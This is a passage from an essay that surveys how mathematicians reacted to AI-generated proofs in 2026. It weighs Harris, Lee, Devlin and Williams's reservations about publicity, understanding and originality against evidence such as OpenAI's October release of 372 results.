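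Aaronson had been 97 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. He went down to 95 per cent when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because some hard problems had turned out to be a little easier than people thought. The new proofs brought him back to 96 per cent. He asked whether AI would prove P ≠ NP tomorrow, next month or in a year, and answered, "Who the hell knows?" He also returned to his image from May of a "terrifying rollercoaster", praying that at the bottom is a world he and his children will be glad to live in.

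By the next day he was less uncertain. He had seen OpenAI announce that the least work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^(9/4), which settled a question open since the late 1960s. An algorithm from October had already achieved that rate, and the new proof showed that no algorithm can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

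Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, disagrees. In October, the blog's *Open No More* (2026) had noted that none of OpenAI's 372 results brought P versus NP any closer. On 3 December, its *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) told readers who expected AI to settle the problem soon, "don't hold your breath". The November results weaken the October argument because they rule out fast methods, as a proof of P ≠ NP would have to. But they apply to methods built from arithmetic operations, while P versus NP is about every possible program.

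## Michael Harris, Melissa Lee and Keith Devlin: reservations about what the result shows

Some mathematicians accepted the proof but doubted the conclusions others drew from it. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, disliked the publicity. Melissa Lee of Monash University in Australia and Keith Devlin, a columnist for the Mathematical Association of America, thought the model had succeeded through knowledge and effort, and Lee wondered whether it could do more than that. OpenAI hadn't invited any of them to comment.

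### An announcement before a share sale

Harris subtitled his post *About that Erdős problem* "Another missed opportunity for mathematicians". He says little about the mathematics except that the construction takes less than five pages. He writes that he had been busy with the usual work of a mathematician, which the news media seldom notice and which he expects to continue for the foreseeable future.

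Most of the post is about the week of the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and SpaceX had already filed to do so. New Nasdaq rules would bring such companies into stock indexes soon after they listed, exposing many people's pensions to their losses as well as their profits. Meanwhile, students booed Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt at a graduation ceremony, and President Trump put off regulating AI.

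Harris thinks the nine commentators should have used the attention to say something about all this. He finds three passages worth quoting: Wang's questions about the social contract, Wood's warning about false proofs, and Gowers's aside that solving many problems with large models might be too expensive and "environmentally unfriendly". He leaves out Wood's complaint about missing citations, although his post ends with a quotation about who owns and profits from work that AI companies have used. His criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI had asked the nine to comment on a proof.

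Harris gives his own opinion of the announcement by quoting the computer scientist Cal Newport: "There are few markets smaller and less lucrative than professional academic mathematics." The line comes from an email that Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Newport argued that if the model were generally brilliant, OpenAI would have shown it making money for businesses. He also wrote that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript, the claim that Litt later corrected on Aaronson's blog.

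In *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay that Boston Review published in June, Harris says he thinks the companies want mathematics to bring them attention. He points out that a Millennium Prize is worth less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025, which implies spending of more than $50 billion that year. But a famous solution brings prestige, which attracts investors.

That is plausible, but a company can have a financial motive for announcing a correct and important theorem. The timing is weak evidence of anything more, since OpenAI seems to have obtained the proof only about two weeks before the announcement and needed some of that time to have it checked. The company also chose the first commentators and then displayed their most favourable remarks, which is better evidence.

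Independent tests should have shown whether the publicity greatly exaggerated what AI could do. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Harris had welcomed one such test, First Proof, because journalists could for once report on a project that the industry hadn't sponsored. In June its organisers announced the results of a second round (Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Washington Post). Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems on ten new problems. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave a correct solution. The solutions ranged from flawless to failed, so the systems were unreliable but clearly capable of research-level work.

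### A famous name

In Boston Review, Harris calls the disproof itself "arguably of less intrinsic interest" than a theorem in algebraic geometry that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia proved in March. He thinks the press treated the disproof as a historic breakthrough because Erdős's name worked like a brand and because of OpenAI's public relations.

He gives no reasons for ranking the two theorems this way. A reader of Marcus who identifies himself as a mathematician similarly said that the solution was about as difficult as earlier AI solutions to less famous Erdős problems. Gowers disagreed, because he thought no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of the *Annals*.

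What other mathematicians do with a solution is a better guide to how interesting it is than the fame of the problem, and here the evidence goes against Harris. Within a week, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had used the disproof's central idea against the sum-product conjecture. The Aletheia theorem may still be the more interesting result, but Harris would need to explain why.

### Proofs that make people wiser

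Harris mainly worries that the industry's publicity gives people the wrong idea of what mathematics is for. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, a column for Columbia's news site, he says the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. He likes the Russian mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "is a proof that makes us wiser".

One of Harris's examples in Boston Review is the Four Color Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computer time. Harris writes that nobody seriously doubted the reasoning behind the calculations. But Frank Bonsall, a British mathematician, objected that people can't gain their own understanding of a proof if part of it is "hidden away in a box".

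The disproof of the unit distance conjecture does well by this standard. Number theorists could read it in a few pages, and Bloom learned enough from it and the surrounding theory to write an explanation for others. So an AI proof can make people wiser, though getting the full benefit took some human work.

The Riemann hypothesis is much closer to what Harris feared. He wrote in June that mathematicians who worry about becoming obsolete often treat an AI proof of it as the "point of no return", and that many imagine a proof a million lines long. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge's formal proof in November was 17 times that length, and that its accompanying announcement was four pages long.

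Harris had argued that computer calculations already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose. Mathematicians wanted a proof to learn why the primes are distributed as they are. Someone could answer him by extracting a readable explanation from the 17 million lines, but nobody has yet.

Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University holds a stronger version of this view. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. A new theorem could not refute this, because Collas would class it as more residue. His claim is about what people should value, so someone can agree with him and still expect AI to prove everything.

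András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He doesn't want mathematicians to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He says he fears for his job too, but thinks people often confuse that fear with the purpose of research.

### Known ideas and conceptual leaps

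In an article in The Conversation on 26 May, Lee divides mathematical research into three parts: expertise built up over years, sustained effort to apply it creatively, and occasional leaps that change how people understand a problem. She thinks AI models excel at the first two, because they have learned from a vast literature and can follow huge numbers of speculative ideas without running out of time. She credits the disproof mainly to that persistence. She writes that it "remains unclear" whether AI can make the leaps.

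As a young set theorist, Devlin joined a discussion in Budapest where Erdős posed problems over coffee. Many were soon answered, but a few turned out to be out of reach. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Devlin calls the disproof "a real mathematical discovery". He says that the model, being a language model, was using ideas that mathematicians had already explored. He attributes its success to working from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and making a considerable effort to apply known approaches.

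This leaves out how much the model had to know. The geometer on Aaronson's blog also supposed that Erdős was wrong and tried hard, but didn't succeed because he or she lacked the necessary algebra. The model learned from text, but people do too, so this doesn't show that all its ideas were already known. Alon and his co-authors traced most of the ingredients to earlier work but considered the growing degree of the fields new.

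Devlin adds that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity". The student would have risked years on an unpopular idea, while OpenAI risked only some computing time, which is a reason to admire the student more. But the theorem would be equally good, and nobody would dismiss the student for using known approaches.

People often put this reservation more strongly, saying that AI recombines ideas but doesn't originate them. If they mean only that each ingredient existed before, the same is true of many human proofs, such as Huang's short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which used textbook algebra. The claim separates machines from people only if people also do something else, such as inventing a concept that changes how others think. Shankar thought the disproof already showed that models can have original ideas.

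One could test the stronger claim by looking for a concept that first appears in an AI proof and that mathematicians then name, teach and use on unrelated problems. That takes time, so not finding one a few months after a proof is little evidence against the claim. A proof that approached an old problem in an unexpected way would be enough for Lee's version. There was arguably a small example in April, before she wrote, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 by avoiding the first step that every expert had taken.

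Lee saw the Jacobian counterexample as another reason to take AI's discoveries seriously. In July she suggested in Monash Lens that AI might be as valuable for finding unexpected mathematical objects as for constructing proofs.

### Choosing the question

Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, had a different doubt. She told the Washington Post that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pull a statement out of "a box of conjectures" and try to prove it. Johnson reports that she compared this with geology. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that probably isn't an interesting question, and scientists have to work out which directions will be fruitful.

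Sébastien Bubeck largely agreed with her, even though his employer, OpenAI, had reason to claim more. He said that when he solves a problem, it is part of a broader program, and that "these models don't have broader agendas".

To refute Williams, a model would have to pose a question that specialists found worth years of work, not just solve the problems it was given, however hard. In Boston Review, Harris describes a case where a computer helped people pose such a question. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a Cambridge computer to study the solutions of cubic equations, and the results led them to a conjecture that is now one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The computer did the calculations, and the mathematicians recognised what was worth conjecturing. If a model did both, and mathematicians took up its conjecture, Williams's reservation would be much weaker.

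### Reactions from October

OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October tested several of these reservations. Two days later, Proofs and Prompts published a collection of short reactions, each signed with a name but no job title or university. The hosts wanted to record gut feelings, and most contributors had not had time to study the proofs.

Roman Sauer called two solutions "deeply creative" and found the same trick of his in both. He begins with the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. His own trick had surprised him several times. He had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about the large-scale curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert had taken that work further in another paper. The model drew on both papers.

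So the AI was recombining ideas, as Devlin would expect. But Sauer, who knows better than almost anyone where his trick normally applies, was stunned to see it solve these two problems. His reaction makes it hard to dismiss recombination as a minor skill, but it doesn't show that a model can invent such a trick, which would be better evidence of the leaps Lee had in mind.

Xiaolei Wu's reaction counts against Harris's explanation based on fame. Wu woke to messages listing the results. In group theory, the list covered "almost all the major open problems in my field", including one he had tried many times to solve with ChatGPT. He had expected such a day about a year later. Most of these problems have no name that newspaper readers would recognise, yet they impressed Wu. He noticed that some people were still calling the solved problems in their own fields unimportant, and felt that he was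 past that stage.

In May, Harris believed that ordinary mathematical work would continue much as before. That is also harder to believe now. Henry Bradford felt disoriented, and he worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning mathematics.

These events do much less to weaken Harris's complaints about the industry. Henry Wilton listed at least a dozen of the solved problems that he cares about and expected that checking and digesting the solutions would take months. He describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives the field structure and long-term goals. OpenAI had named no authors and sent nothing to journals, and he wrote that it had not disclosed how it chose the problems or how often the model failed.

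Some of that information soon became available. In May, Marcus had complained that the public had "a numerator but not a denominator". By 10 October, Leech and colleagues could report both figures for the new release. Its success rate was about 9 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems. Only ten of the papers came with their prompts. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

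OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI also published procedures for revising the papers and adding citations. These steps partly address Wood's complaint from May, but OpenAI still decided what to release and when.

The October results barely affect Lauren Williams's point about questions, because the model was answering questions that already existed. Another contributor, Nicholas Williams, makes the same point in Proofs and Prompts, saying that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. But he feels that the era when the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart has ended, and he is sad about it because he likes solving them.

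Sauer warns against relying on such distinctions. He writes that if mathematicians "defensively narrow" their attention to whatever still seems human, their role will keep shrinking. He would rather they radically expand their idea of what a mathematician does. The training problem that worries Bradford makes that harder, since people usually learn which questions are fruitful by spending years trying to answer some.
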